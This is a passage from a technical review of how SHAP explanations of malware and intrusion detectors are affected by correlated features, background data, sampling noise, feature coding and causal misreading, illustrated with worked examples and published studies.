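Lemma 1 concerns groups of features, such as the byte histogram or the import table. If two sets of groups are statistically dependent, combining one set from one file with the other set from another file produces rows with a different distribution from real files. The lemma does not prove that these combinations are impossible, although the paper describes them as ones no real executable would have. In the ten-file example from the start, entropy and the memory-writing import have a correlation of 0.6, but all four combinations occur, so mixing files changes how common each combination is without creating an impossible one.

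Lemma 2 covers exact redundancy. Suppose that $m$ features each fully reveal the same hidden factor, such as the packing method, and the detector uses only one of them. Conditional SHAP gives each feature the same value:

$$\phi_j=\frac{1}{m}\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\bigr)$$

The first of these features to be revealed accounts for the whole change in output, and the rest add nothing. Each of the $m$ features has a $1/m$ chance of coming first, so with four features, the one the detector uses gets only a quarter of the credit.

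Lemma 3 extends this to proxy features, which reveal the used feature only in part. If the detector computes $g(B)$ and ignores $R$, the value of $R$ is

$$\phi_R=\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r]-\mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr)$$

Lemma 4 shows that the sign of this value can depend on the dataset. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for high entropy and 0 otherwise, and ignores whether the file is an installer. Half of all files have high entropy. If 80% of installers have high entropy in one dataset, the value for being an installer is ½ × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.15. If 20% do in another, the value is −0.15. Being an installer would appear to make a file more suspicious to the same detector in the first dataset and less suspicious in the second.

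These proofs are sound and close to earlier results. How much they matter for a real detector depends on how strongly its features overlap and whether its explanations use the conditional rule.

### How dependent malware features are

Mohseni and colleagues measured the correlation between feature groups in three datasets. In EMBER's 2018 data, byte histograms, strings and byte entropy were correlated with one another, and more weakly with section and header features. The correlations among the first three were stronger in BODMAS, a dataset for studying how Windows malware changes over time. This is good evidence that the groups are not independent, although an average correlation between groups doesn't show how many columns are nearly identical.

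For EMBER2024, the team used a different measure, interaction information, which is how much two feature groups together reveal about the prediction beyond what each reveals separately. The highest values, about 0.20 bits, were among the header, imports, digital signature and data directories (a table of pointers to other parts of the program). The team treats these values as evidence that marginal SHAP evaluates the model on unrealistic files.

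The EMBER2024 result shows that groups of features work together, but not that they depend on each other in the way Lemma 1 requires, because two independent features can have high interaction information. For example, the earlier detector flags a file if exactly one of publisher name and signature is present. Neither feature alone helps predict its output, but together they determine it. All four combinations were equally common, so mixing features from different files produces no unusual combinations, and marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

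### Did the detector stay fixed?

The team then tested Lemma 2 on EMBER's 2018 data by adding exact copies of existing columns. Their LightGBM and XGBoost detectors both had an AUC of 0.990 on that data, so a randomly chosen malicious file scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 99% of the time.

A LightGBM experiment paired 20 features with one copy each. The originals' total attribution fell from 4.08 to 2.061, while the copies received 2.262. This 49.5% loss is close to the 50% that Lemma 2 predicts. When the number of added copies ranged from 0 to 100, the mean loss was 44.6% for LightGBM (median 44.3%) and 37.9% for XGBoost (median 28.9%). The XGBoost results varied widely, with some feature groups losing more than 80% of their attribution and others briefly gaining some.

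Mohseni and colleagues write that the detector stayed fixed and only the SHAP allocation changed. Their description of the experiment does not name the SHAP algorithm, but these models usually use TreeSHAP, which gives credit only to features that some tree splits on. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about the path-dependent version, where the trees contain no information about columns outside the model. With TreeSHAP, every copy would have scored zero if the original trees had stayed in place.

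The paper's explanation also points to retraining, since both causes it gives occur during training. It attributes the LightGBM result to how the model distributes its splits among the copies, and the unstable XGBoost result to split selection and tie-breaking.

The numbers also support this. Exact conditional SHAP gives identical columns equal credit, so each original should have tied with its copy, but the copies received about 10% more in total. Lemma 2 also predicts a loss of about 99% for a feature with 100 copies, but the LightGBM losses settled between 40% and 50%. The team suggests that LightGBM uses only a few of the copies, which would again be a result of how it builds trees.

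The experiment therefore almost certainly measured how training spreads reliance over copies, perhaps with some further redistribution by path-dependent TreeSHAP. With a single copy, an even split during training and an even split by conditional SHAP both predict a loss of 50%, so the close match doesn't distinguish between them. Neither does the unchanged accuracy, since a retrained detector can be equally accurate using different columns.

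The detector had come to use the copies, so crediting them was not a mistake. The result is still a practical warning for a security team, because adding redundant columns can halve a feature's score without making the underlying signal less important. To test Lemma 2 itself, the team would need to keep the original trees, add the copies only to the data and calculate conditional SHAP with a method that accounts for the copies.

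### Disagreement in intrusion detection

Flow tables contain many overlapping measurements, so equally accurate detectors can have quite different feature rankings. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) compares decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks on two datasets. For the decision trees, it compares SHAP with permutation importance and the trees' own importance scores.

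On traffic from a 5G test network, the three methods gave the same top two features for the trees, and these did not change with the random seed. On the UDPLag dataset of denial-of-service traffic, even SHAP rankings for the same type of tree changed with the seed. One run ranked maximum packet length, minimum forward segment size and bytes per second highest, while another ranked the total and maximum time between forward packets first, followed by forward header length.

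Some of this looks like near-identical features replacing each other in the ranking. The first run's top six included "Fwd Header Length", and the second run's included "Fwd Header Length.1". The pandas library adds such a suffix when a table repeats a column name, so the two columns probably hold the same measurement.

Subasi and colleagues also removed features that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with another feature. This eliminated 15 of 91 features in the 5G data and 30 of 77 in UDPLag. The top features changed again, which they count as further inconsistency. Part of that change is inevitable because a removed feature cannot appear in the new ranking. If the feature that replaces it carries the same information, the two rankings may reflect the same signal under different names.

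In a stricter test, the team trained a new decision tree on only the top three features from each ranking. A set of features passed if its tree reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.95. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and works better than ordinary accuracy when one class is rare. Only one of five sets passed on the 5G data, and four of eleven passed on UDPLag. The top few features may therefore leave out much of what a detector needs, especially if several of them overlap.

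Subasi and colleagues go too far in concluding that feature-based explanations have no tangible practical value for cybersecurity experts. Their UDPLag results are a good reason to distrust the exact order of features in a single ranking, but the 5G results are stable, which shows that the problem depends on the data.

Explanation methods can also disagree because they measure different things. LIME, another common method, fits a simple linear model to a detector's behaviour around one input. Aas and colleagues explain that SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction over all inputs, while LIME compares it with the average over similar inputs. A feature that separates one kind of traffic from the rest, but varies little within that kind, could therefore rank high in SHAP and low in LIME even if no features are correlated.

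### Grouping correlated features

Switching to a different importance measure does not necessarily help with correlated features. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) compares Shapley values with LOCO, a score that measures how much accuracy falls when a feature is left out of the model. Suppose an outcome depends on one feature with coefficient $\beta$ and variance 1, and $d-1$ other features are identical to it. The Shapley importance, based here on prediction error, is $\beta^2/d$ for each feature, and the LOCO score is zero for each. With $\beta=2$, the Shapley importance is 4 for a single feature and 0.5 for each of eight identical features.

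The same authors also consider what LOCO would be if the feature were independent of the others. They call this a "Faustian bargain" because it removes the effect of correlation but makes the estimate depend on regions with little data, much as marginal SHAP does.

An alternative is to report one score for a whole set of correlated features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* proposes combining the Shapley values of dependent features in this way. For a global ranking, the signed values within a group $G$ should be added for each file before taking the absolute value:

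$$I_G=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i(x^{(k)})\Bigr|$$

In the first example, the two entropy columns then score 1.0 together and rank ahead of the missing signature again. The order of the steps matters because the contributions of correlated features can cancel. Suppose two identical yes/no columns are "yes" in half of the files and have coefficients of 3 and −2.5. Their separate marginal scores are 1.5 and 1.25, a total of 2.75, but together they move each file's score only 0.25 from the average.

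Grouping would probably have removed most of the effect that Mohseni and colleagues found. The originals and copies together received 4.32, up 6% from 4.08 before the copies were added, instead of a loss of 49.5%. The true group score could be lower, because these totals ignore any cancellation between an original and its copy.

When features interact, adding up their separate SHAP values is not always enough. In the example with A, B and the copy C, the values for B and C summed to 0.333, although B had scored 0.375 without C. Treating B and C as a single player in the Shapley calculation restores the score of 0.375 for both the pair and A. Marginal SHAP then also takes both columns from the same background file, so it never evaluates a row where B and C differ.

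Grouping does not prevent unrealistic combinations across groups. Lemma 1 is about whole groups, and Mohseni and colleagues found dependence between the standard groups in malware data. Treating the byte histogram and the byte-entropy histogram as two players would still combine one file's byte counts with another file's entropy. Putting both in one larger group prevents this but gives a less specific explanation.

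The ranking also depends on how the analyst groups the features. A group of 256 byte counts has more chances to influence the detector's score than a single timestamp, so a group's high importance doesn't mean that every column in it matters. To find out which columns the detector uses, the team still needs the marginal SHAP values for each column.

### Selecting features before training

Teams can also remove overlapping columns before they train the detector. If they keep only one of several exact copies, the model cannot split its reliance among them, and the signal appears as a single bar in the ranking, although the choice of which copy to keep is arbitrary.

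In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether such selection makes SHAP and LIME agree more often. They started with artificial datasets containing five informative features, then added as many as 50 more of one type: informative features, exact copies, linear combinations of other features, or noise. Six selection methods each kept ten features. They measured agreement as the overlap between SHAP's and LIME's five most important features, counting a match only if the signs also agreed.

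Clustering correlated features and keeping one from each cluster worked best when the extra features were exact copies of others. Scoring each feature separately by its association with the label did worse than no feature selection, because it tended to keep the top feature together with its copies. Clustering performed badly when the extra features were noise, because unrelated noise columns formed their own clusters and were selected in place of useful features.

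The results were less clear on three real intrusion datasets. Feature selection usually increased agreement only slightly, and sometimes reduced it. On CICIDS2017, selection cut around 70 features to ten. With a neural network as the detector, the method that improved agreement most also lowered the F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, by roughly 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, agreement was already high and some selection methods made it significantly worse.

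Agreement between SHAP and LIME is also an incomplete measure of success. In one of the artificial tests, choosing features at random gave the best agreement on feature order but much lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the random choice may have left only one strong feature, making it easy for both methods to pick the same one.

Removing a correlated feature can also remove information. In a small regression test, Dietz and colleagues predicted the sum of two highly correlated inputs, one linear and one exponential. A linear model had a mean squared error of 0.53 with only the first input, 69.8 with only the second and 0 with both. The corresponding errors for a random forest were 0.60, 0.62 and 0.56, so the effect of removing an input depended heavily on the type of model.

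Exact copies are the safest columns to remove, since the remaining copy carries all their information. Columns that are only strongly correlated may each contribute something, especially to a linear detector. Keeping them and reporting a group score alongside the individual scores avoids changing the detector just to make its ranking easier to read.

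## Background data, samples and feature coding

SHAP feature rankings can change with the background data even when the detector, SHAP algorithm and columns are fixed, because every SHAP value measures a difference from that background. In a linear detector, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its background mean, so a new background changes the SHAP values.

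### The background sets the comparison

Suppose a linear detector has two yes/no features. Feature A has a coefficient of 1.0 and occurs in 90% of malware and 10% of benign files. Feature B has a coefficient of 1.2 and occurs in half of each. A team explains the malware twice, once with benign files as the background and once with malware:

| | Benign background | Malware background |
|---|---|---|
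| Background mean of A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| SHAP value of A, present / absent | 0.9 / −0.1 | 0.1 / −0.9 |
| SHAP value of B, present / absent | 0.6 / −0.6 | 0.6 / −0.6 |
| **Mean absolute SHAP of A** | **0.82** | **0.18** |
| **Mean absolute SHAP of B** | **0.60** | **0.60** |

A's score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the first case and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the second. The ranking reverses, even though the model and the explained files are the same.

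Both rankings are correct. With a benign background, SHAP values explain why the detector scores malware differently from benign files, which is what someone needs to justify an alert. A matters in this comparison because few benign files have it. Someone asking why part of a malware collection gets low scores needs a malware background, which explains why some malware scores higher than other malware. A explains little of that difference because nearly all malware has it.

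Even with benign files as the background, B has an importance of 0.60, although it is equally common in both classes and cannot explain why malware scores higher on average. B's positive and negative SHAP values cancel to an average of zero, while A's signed values average 0.8. The signed averages therefore show more clearly than the importance ranking which feature separates the classes.

Many teams choose neither background and pass a random sample of the training data. If a share $s$ of that sample is malware, A scores $0.82 - 0.64s$, so B ranks first once malware makes up more than about 34% of the background. Security datasets often exceed that. NSL-KDD, a common intrusion dataset, has 77,054 benign records out of 148,517, so about 48% are attacks. With that mix, A would score 0.51 and B would lead. The comparison is then with the average training record, a blend of attacks and normal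 activity that few real networks resemble. (In the SHAP library, supplying a background can also change which tree algorithm runs.)

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing a background that fits the user's contrastive question. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how much this choice matters, using a model that adds four inputs, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values equal the inputs. Against 100 rows drawn at random between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, so the smallest input now has the SHAP value furthest from zero. No file is an obvious neutral reference for a malware detector in the way that zero is for a sum.

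An analyst can also choose a background to suit each input. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) groups the training data into clusters and uses one cluster as the background. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compares each anomaly with rows that resemble it. For malware, an analyst could compare a suspicious installer with other installers, which removes credit for features that all installers share.

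A background can be too close to the input being explained. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) tested a background centred on that input and found nonzero values only for strongly nonlinear functions or ones with a symmetric shape. Zeros are expected for a linear model, where a feature gets zero if its value equals its background mean. Changing the background from file to file also makes a global ranking hard to interpret, because the average then combines SHAP values measured against different backgrounds.

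The freedom to choose a background can also be used to deceive. *RelShap* (2026) cites an earlier study, Fool SHAP, in which a manipulated background substantially distorted the explanations. According to *RelShap*, the choice between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference when their distributions match, and the danger comes from backgrounds that have shifted away from the training distribution. This fits the example above, where A's scores are similar for two random samples of benign files but differ between benign files and malware.

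### Noise from small backgrounds

Choosing benign files as the background determines what the malware is compared against, and drawing 100 of them instead of using them all adds sampling noise. In the example, a sample of 100 benign files contains about ten with feature A, typically varying by about three. This variation moves A's score by about 0.024. It doesn't change B's score, because half of the explained malware has B and the errors cancel. B could overtake A only if the sample contained at least 38 files with A, which almost never happens.

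With a background split evenly between malware and benign files, the scores are closer, at 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. A would then wrongly rank first in about 13% of samples of 20 rows, but in only 0.6% of samples of 100. Adding rows reduces this error, but the background remains a mix of malware and benign files.

*An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how much SHAP values vary with the random choice of background data. The researchers trained a small neural network on 31,442 intensive care admissions to predict deaths, then explained its output for another 13,476. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes between 100 and 1,000 rows. In theory, ten times as many rows should cut the variance of the SHAP values about tenfold. The measured reduction ranged from about 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for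 sodium.

They then split each global ranking into quarters and compared the rankings in pairs. The Jaccard index is the number of features two sets share divided by the number of distinct features across both. It averaged 0.868 across the quarters with 100 background rows and 0.924 with 1,000. A stricter score, which checks whether the same features follow one another, was lower, rising from 0.432 to 0.644. Features mostly stayed in the same quarter of the ranking, but their order often differed.

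In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that even the leading feature for a single prediction can change when the explanation is repeated. They explained predictions from five types of model on four datasets about income, credit and diabetes. They kept each trained model fixed and repeated the explanation with five random backgrounds of 100 rows. For a transformer network, pairs of runs disagreed on the three most important features in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset.

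The least stable results came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on that dataset, compared with 4.4% on German Credit, which has 988 loan applicants. The method could evaluate every combination of the ten features, so the background sample probably caused most of the disagreement. With 1,600 background rows, the share of comparisons with a different top three fell from 49% to 19%.

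Hwang and colleagues also tested k-means, which replaces the background with a few cluster centres. The results hardly changed between runs, but they often disagreed with those from the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of comparisons with k-means and 6% with random rows. K-means removed most of the noise by changing what predictions were compared against, so repeatable output is poor evidence that a background represents the data.

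Retraining the model also changes the explanations. On the two small datasets, it generally changed them more than redrawing the background data did, but on the two large datasets, redrawing the background changed them more. A security team with millions of files might expect the same result as on the large datasets, although none of the four concerns security.

Global rankings should be steadier than these rankings for single people, because averaging removes errors that differ between inputs. Averaging works less well for errors in the background, which all inputs share. In a linear detector, a wrong background mean shifts a feature's SHAP value by the same amount for every file, so explaining more files does not correct it. The shift cancels only where some values are positive and others negative, as with feature B.

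In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that global SHAP rankings changed little with the number of rows used to compute them. Their method adds the direction and uncertainty of each effect to a SHAP ranking. They trained random forests on seven regression datasets, with 20 random splits of each, and compared rankings from 50, 100 or 300 rows with a reference ranking from up to 600. Even with 50 rows, the average rank correlation was between 0.96 and 1.00, and the top five features overlapped by 92% to 100%.

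Those figures are encouraging, but they overstate how stable the rankings are. Two of the datasets have no more than five usable features, so their top five could not change. The small samples and the reference also came from the same pool and probably shared rows. The ranking for an EMBER2024 detector may be much less stable, because it has 2,568 features, many with similar scores.

### Why middle ranks swap

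Two features change places when the noise in the difference between their scores is larger than the gap. The gaps are often wide near the top of a ranking and narrow further down. Take five invented scores from 400 explained files:

| Feature | Score | Features clearly above | Features clearly below | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section entropy | 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Imports | 0.60 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
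| File size | 0.32 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Timestamp | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| String count | 0.10 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the difference between any two features' absolute SHAP values has a standard deviation of 0.6 across files. The standard error of the average difference is then $0.6/\sqrt{400} = 0.03$. Entropy leads imports by more than 13 standard errors, so a new sample would almost never reverse their order. File size leads the timestamp by only 0.02. Even if that is the true gap, a new sample of 400 files would put the timestamp ahead about a quarter of the time. With about 8,100 files, the gap would be three standard errors wide.

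The bottom of a tree detector's ranking is often stable because TreeSHAP assigns a value of zero to any feature that no tree splits on, whichever files the analyst explains.

Yuan and colleagues observed this pattern, with more agreement in the top and bottom quarters than in the middle two. Their way of counting exaggerates it somewhat, since a feature can leave the top quarter only by falling but can leave a middle quarter by rising or falling. The top features can also change frequently, as they do on Give Me Some Credit, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that small differences between those features explain this.

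### Putting an interval on a rank

*Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) shows that a natural measure of this uncertainty, the bootstrap interval, fails to cover the true ranks, meaning the ranks that an unlimited number of explained inputs would give. To build these intervals, one resamples the explained files with replacement, ranks the features again each time, and takes the middle 95% of each feature's ranks. One likely reason they fail is that each resample starts from the observed scores and so reproduces chance gaps between them as if they were real.

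Their own method compares features in pairs. For each pair, it subtracts one feature's absolute SHAP value from the other's on every explained input, then tests whether the average difference could be chance. Working with differences on the same input accounts for any correlation between the two features' values. With $d$ features and rank 1 as the most important, feature $j$'s interval runs from

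$$L_j = 1 + \#\{\text{features significantly above } j\} \quad\text{to}\quad U_j = d - \#\{\text{features significantly below } j\}$$

In the table, two features are clearly above file size and one is clearly below it, so its interval runs from 3 to 4.

Testing many pairs produces some false differences, so the method has to correct for the number of tests. One of the two corrections that Neuhof and Benjamini use, Min-P, relies on resampling. In outline, an analyst would:

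1. Make a table of absolute SHAP values with one row per file, and compute a p-value for each pair of features.
2. Shift the differences for each pair so that their average is zero, which simulates features that are equally important.
3. Resample whole rows with replacement many times, recording the smallest p-value across all pairs each time.
4. Count a real difference as significant only if its p-value is below all but the lowest 5% of those recorded values.

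With a 5% error rate, there is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals simultaneously contain their features' true ranks. The guarantee therefore still holds if the analyst later looks only at the top ten features.

Neuhof and Benjamini illustrate the need for such intervals with a model of bicycle rentals. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each and found that two features, the month and whether it was a working day, regularly swapped ranks. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and the other in 29.1%. A single bar plot would show only one of these orders.

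Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the intervals wide. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that corrections such as Holm's, which Neuhof and Benjamini also use, inflate p-values roughly in proportion to the square of the number of features. With 2,568 features there are about 6.6 million one-sided comparisons, so the strictest threshold is a p-value of about 8 in a billion. A team could reduce the number of comparisons by ranking groups of features, or by choosing a shortlist using half of the files and testing it on the other half.

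Many files in a malware collection can be near-copies from one family, and treating them as independent makes the intervals too narrow. Resampling whole families avoids this. Rare indicators are harder to handle because resampling cannot measure the importance of a feature that is absent from the sample.

Resampling the explained files also doesn't capture the noise from sampling the background data. An analyst can measure this noise by drawing several background samples of the same kind and recording each feature's best and worst rank. Hwang and colleagues did this for a loan applicant to whom their model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. Over five runs, the applicant's credit amount ranked from first to sixth and credit history from third to eleventh. No feature ranked in the top three in four or more of the runs.

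### Which traffic counts as normal

Even when the background data are all benign, they can represent different kinds of benign activity. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (Wilkinson and Thomson, 2025) clustered the benign traffic in three intrusion datasets. HDBSCAN found three clusters in NSL-KDD, four in UNSW-NB15 and six in CIC-IDS 2017. A second algorithm found 75, 5 and 35 respectively, many of them tiny, but the two broadly agreed on how to divide the traffic.

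They then trained random forests with each group as a separate class and compared SHAP rankings. For two benign groups in UNSW-NB15, the rankings had a rank-biased overlap of only 0.34 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top of the list. Some of the difference was inevitable because the clustering had separated the groups using the same features that the forests used to recognise them. Labelling the groups did not improve detection. Accuracy on UNSW-NB15 was 86.8% with or without the group labels.

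Subdividing benign traffic can change a SHAP explanation even when it doesn't improve the detector's accuracy. Suppose a linear detector adds 1 to the log-odds of any flow that uses UDP, the protocol that carries most DNS queries, and we want to explain its output for a DNS tunnelling flow. If the background data is all benign traffic, and 10% of those flows use UDP, the UDP feature gets a SHAP value of 0.9. If the background is only benign DNS traffic, nearly all of which uses UDP, the value is close to 0, and features that distinguish tunnelling from ordinary queries rank higher.

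The right background depends on the question. A background drawn from all benign traffic suits a question about the detector as a whole, if the sample has the same mix of services as the network being studied. If the background came from an office network, a factory's ordinary control traffic would look unusual, and the feature ranking would partly reflect the difference between the two sites.

### When the background goes out of date

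Software and traffic change, so a saved background gradually stops representing normal activity. For example, feature A might indicate a new protocol version that 10% of benign flows used when a team saved its background and 90% of current flows use. If its coefficient is 1.0, the feature's score on current flows is 0.82 with the old background and 0.18 with a new one. The old background makes the new version look like a major influence on the detector, but most of the score reflects the change in traffic since the background was saved.

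The sign of a SHAP value can change as well. Lemma 4 of Mohseni and colleagues shows this for unused features under conditional SHAP, but it can also happen under marginal SHAP for features that the detector uses. If longer flows raise the score, a 40-second flow has a positive SHAP value when the background average is 30 seconds and a negative one when it is 50.

*LAMDA* (2025) compared the 100 most important SHAP features for Android malware detection from one month to the next. Both the set of features and their order fluctuated, while another dataset, API Graph, was more stable. The study used KernelSHAP, which relies on sampling, so part of the fluctuation may be noise. Computing the SHAP values twice for the same month would show how much of it is noise.

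*McNdroid* (2026) measured the importance of feature groups as the gap between training and test data grew. Web domains, permissions and restricted system functions stayed near the top among features from the app's code and manifest. But among features from a graph of the app's structure, individual system functions became less important and overall graph statistics became more important.

A change like this could come from the explained files, the background or a retrained model. An analyst can separate these causes by changing one at a time, for instance by explaining the new files with the old model, once with each background. Checking the data without a model also helps. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tests whether features linked to malware or to benign software in the training data keep that link in later months. If many of these links have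 broken, the detector relies on outdated ones, and SHAP values computed with a new background will only describe that reliance more accurately.

Replacing the background data on a schedule makes rankings harder to compare over time because each update changes the reference point. A team that tracks a ranking could keep one fixed background for measuring change and a current one for explaining today's alerts.

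### Binning and recoding features

How a feature is represented in a table can also change its apparent importance. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using XGBoost models that predict income and health insurance coverage from US census data. They ran two kinds of experiment, whose results mean different things.

In one experiment, researchers grouped ages into different numbers of ranges and retrained the model each time. Age moved by as many as 20 places in some people's feature rankings, and where it had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five places. The fewer the ranges, the less important age became. This may reflect a change in the model rather than an error in SHAP, because a model that receives only "under 50" or "50 or over" has less information about age and may rely on it less.

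In the other, they kept the trained model and changed only the data they gave to the explainer. For one person, they replaced exact ages with the median of each of 12 ranges, and age fell from first place to fifth, even though the model's reliance on age had not changed.

For example, suppose a flow detector adds 0.02 to the log-odds per second of duration, and the background flows average 50 seconds. A 100-second flow gets a SHAP value of 0.02 × (100 − 50) = 1.0 for duration. Now suppose a preprocessing step before the SHAP calculation replaces every duration under two minutes with 20 seconds and every longer one with 300 seconds. If 90% of background flows are under two minutes, the new average is 48 seconds, and the same flow gets 0.02 × (20 − 48) = −0.56. That value is correct for a 20-second flow, but the detector scored this flow at 100 seconds.

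Hwang and colleagues then used an optimisation program to choose age ranges that pushed age down the ranking, while requiring the SHAP values to still point to the model's original decision for most people. In the income data, the SHAP values did so for 88.6% of people with two ranges and 94.6% with seven. In the insurance data, merging the White and Black categories likewise brought the importance of race close to zero, while the explanations still matched the original decision for 98% of people.

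Checking only that the decisions match is a weak test, because the score can change a lot without crossing the threshold. A stricter test is to add the SHAP values to the starting value and compare the total with the deployed detector's score for the original input. In the flow example, the total would be 1.6 too low. This test catches changes made only for the explainer, but not problems with a coding that the detector also uses.

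Encoding a categorical feature such as protocol as a separate yes/no column for each category causes two further problems. SHAP splits the feature's importance across the columns, and replacing the columns' values separately can create a network flow that uses two protocols at once. The experiments in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* avoid both problems by treating this encoding as part of the model, so SHAP replaces the original feature as a whole and gives it one SHAP value.

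EMBER's numbered bins for imported functions are harder to repair, because changing the number of bins changes which functions share a column. A function that dominates its bin under one coding could share a bin with a common harmless function under another. If the detector were retrained on the new columns, that shared bin could rank much lower in SHAP importance.

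## Why a high rank does not show causal influence

A suitable background and accurately coded features make a ranking a better description of the detector, but people often mistakenly use rankings to describe attacks. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as that a feature has a positive impact on the outcome.

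In simulations with linear data, SHAP values often failed to match even the direction of a feature's effect. One reason is that a feature that raises the outcome gets a negative SHAP value whenever its value is below average. Dividing the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average recovers the feature's coefficient, which is still not a causal effect.

### Three causal claims

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. If packing ranks first in a malware detector, someone might make any of these claims:

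| Claim | Packing example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the detector's input changes its score | Overwriting the "packed" entry in a file's row lowers the log-odds | Run the detector on the edited row |
| The feature helps make the event malicious | Packing makes a harmless program harmful | Pack a harmless program and watch what it does |
| Acting on the real system changes the attack or its detection | Blocking packed files reduces infections | Block them on some machines and compare |

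SHAP provides evidence only about the detector's input and score. The name "interventional SHAP" hides this limit because it sounds as if the method covers interventions in general. In the argument that Janzing and colleagues make for the marginal rule, the intervention changes only the numbers that the detector receives:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means setting a value instead of observing it. $Y$ is the detector's output, not a property of the outside world, as Janzing and colleagues stress. The formula gives the same result whether packing causes attacks, attacks cause packing, or neither affects the other.

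A SHAP value averages a feature's effect on the score over many combinations of inputs, so it can differ from the effect of a single edit. In the ten-file example from the start, a file with high entropy and the memory-writing import scores 3, and entropy's marginal SHAP value is 1.1. Overwriting only the entropy entry lowers the score to 0, a drop of 3. The SHAP value is smaller because the calculation compares the file with background files, half of which also have high entropy, and includes cases where the import is unknown. To find out what one edit does, an analyst should make the edit and run the detector again.

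Changing the real file could have yet another effect, because one edit can change several of the detector's inputs at once. Lowering a section's entropy means changing its bytes, which also changes the byte histogram and perhaps the strings.

### Detection usually runs from effect to cause

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls prediction causal when it goes from cause to effect, and anticausal when it goes from effect to cause. Its example of anticausal prediction is recognising handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, and the classifier infers the intention from the image. Editing the image doesn't change what the person meant to write.

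Most malware and intrusion detection is anticausal too. Someone sets out to steal passwords, and that purpose leads to certain imports, strings and network connections. The detector infers the purpose from these traces. Bayes' rule shows what it has to learn:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid x)}{P(\text{benign}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{benign})} + \ln\frac{P(x\mid \text{malicious})}{P(x\mid \text{benign})}$$

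The last term compares how often malicious and benign files have the properties $x$, so a feature's weight depends on benign software as much as on malware.

Packing is a good example because both kinds of software use it. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), found packing in at least 75% of the malware that a security vendor had collected from its customers, and in up to 50% of the benign files. They also cite an earlier study of 3 million web downloads, in which 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign files used known packers. Suppose a detector's only feature is packing, and half of the files are malicious. The two sets of figures then lead to very different scores:

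| | Vendor's files | Web downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files packed | 75% | 58% |
| Benign files packed | 50% | 54% |
| Coefficient of packing | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.51 | 0.08 |

The coefficient is the log-odds for a packed file minus the log-odds for an unpacked one. For the vendor's files, this is ln(75/50) − ln(25/50) = 1.10. Packing has about six times the importance in the first collection as in the second, although it does the same thing to a program in both.

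A feature can also cause the label without making the program harmful. Many datasets take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation with Themida, a commercial packer, and uploaded them. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them as malicious. In a dataset labelled this way, packing a harmless program can change its label to "malicious", and a detector trained on those labels learns to predict both the engines' verdicts and real malice.

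### Why blocking packed files need not stop attacks

A causal graph uses arrows to show which things directly affect which others. For packing, a simple version is:

- malicious purpose → harmful code → damage
- malicious purpose → packing, because packing hides the harmful code from antivirus software
- commercial reasons, such as protecting code or shrinking downloads → packing
- packing → high entropy, altered imports and unusual sections → the detector's score

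Packing does not cause damage. The two are correlated because malicious purpose leads to both. Malicious purpose is therefore a *confounder*, a common cause that can make two things correlate even if neither affects the other. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) relies on the fact that packing does not cause damage to test malware detectors. It packs malicious and benign files with a popular tool, UPX, and points out that their behaviour stays the same apart from the unpacking step. If a detector's verdict changes, it must be responding to the packing.

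Aghakhani and colleagues tested this more directly by training a random forest on benign files packed with one set of packers and malicious files packed with another. The detector learned to classify files by their packers, regardless of what the programs did. An attacker could evade such a detector by switching to a packer from the benign set.
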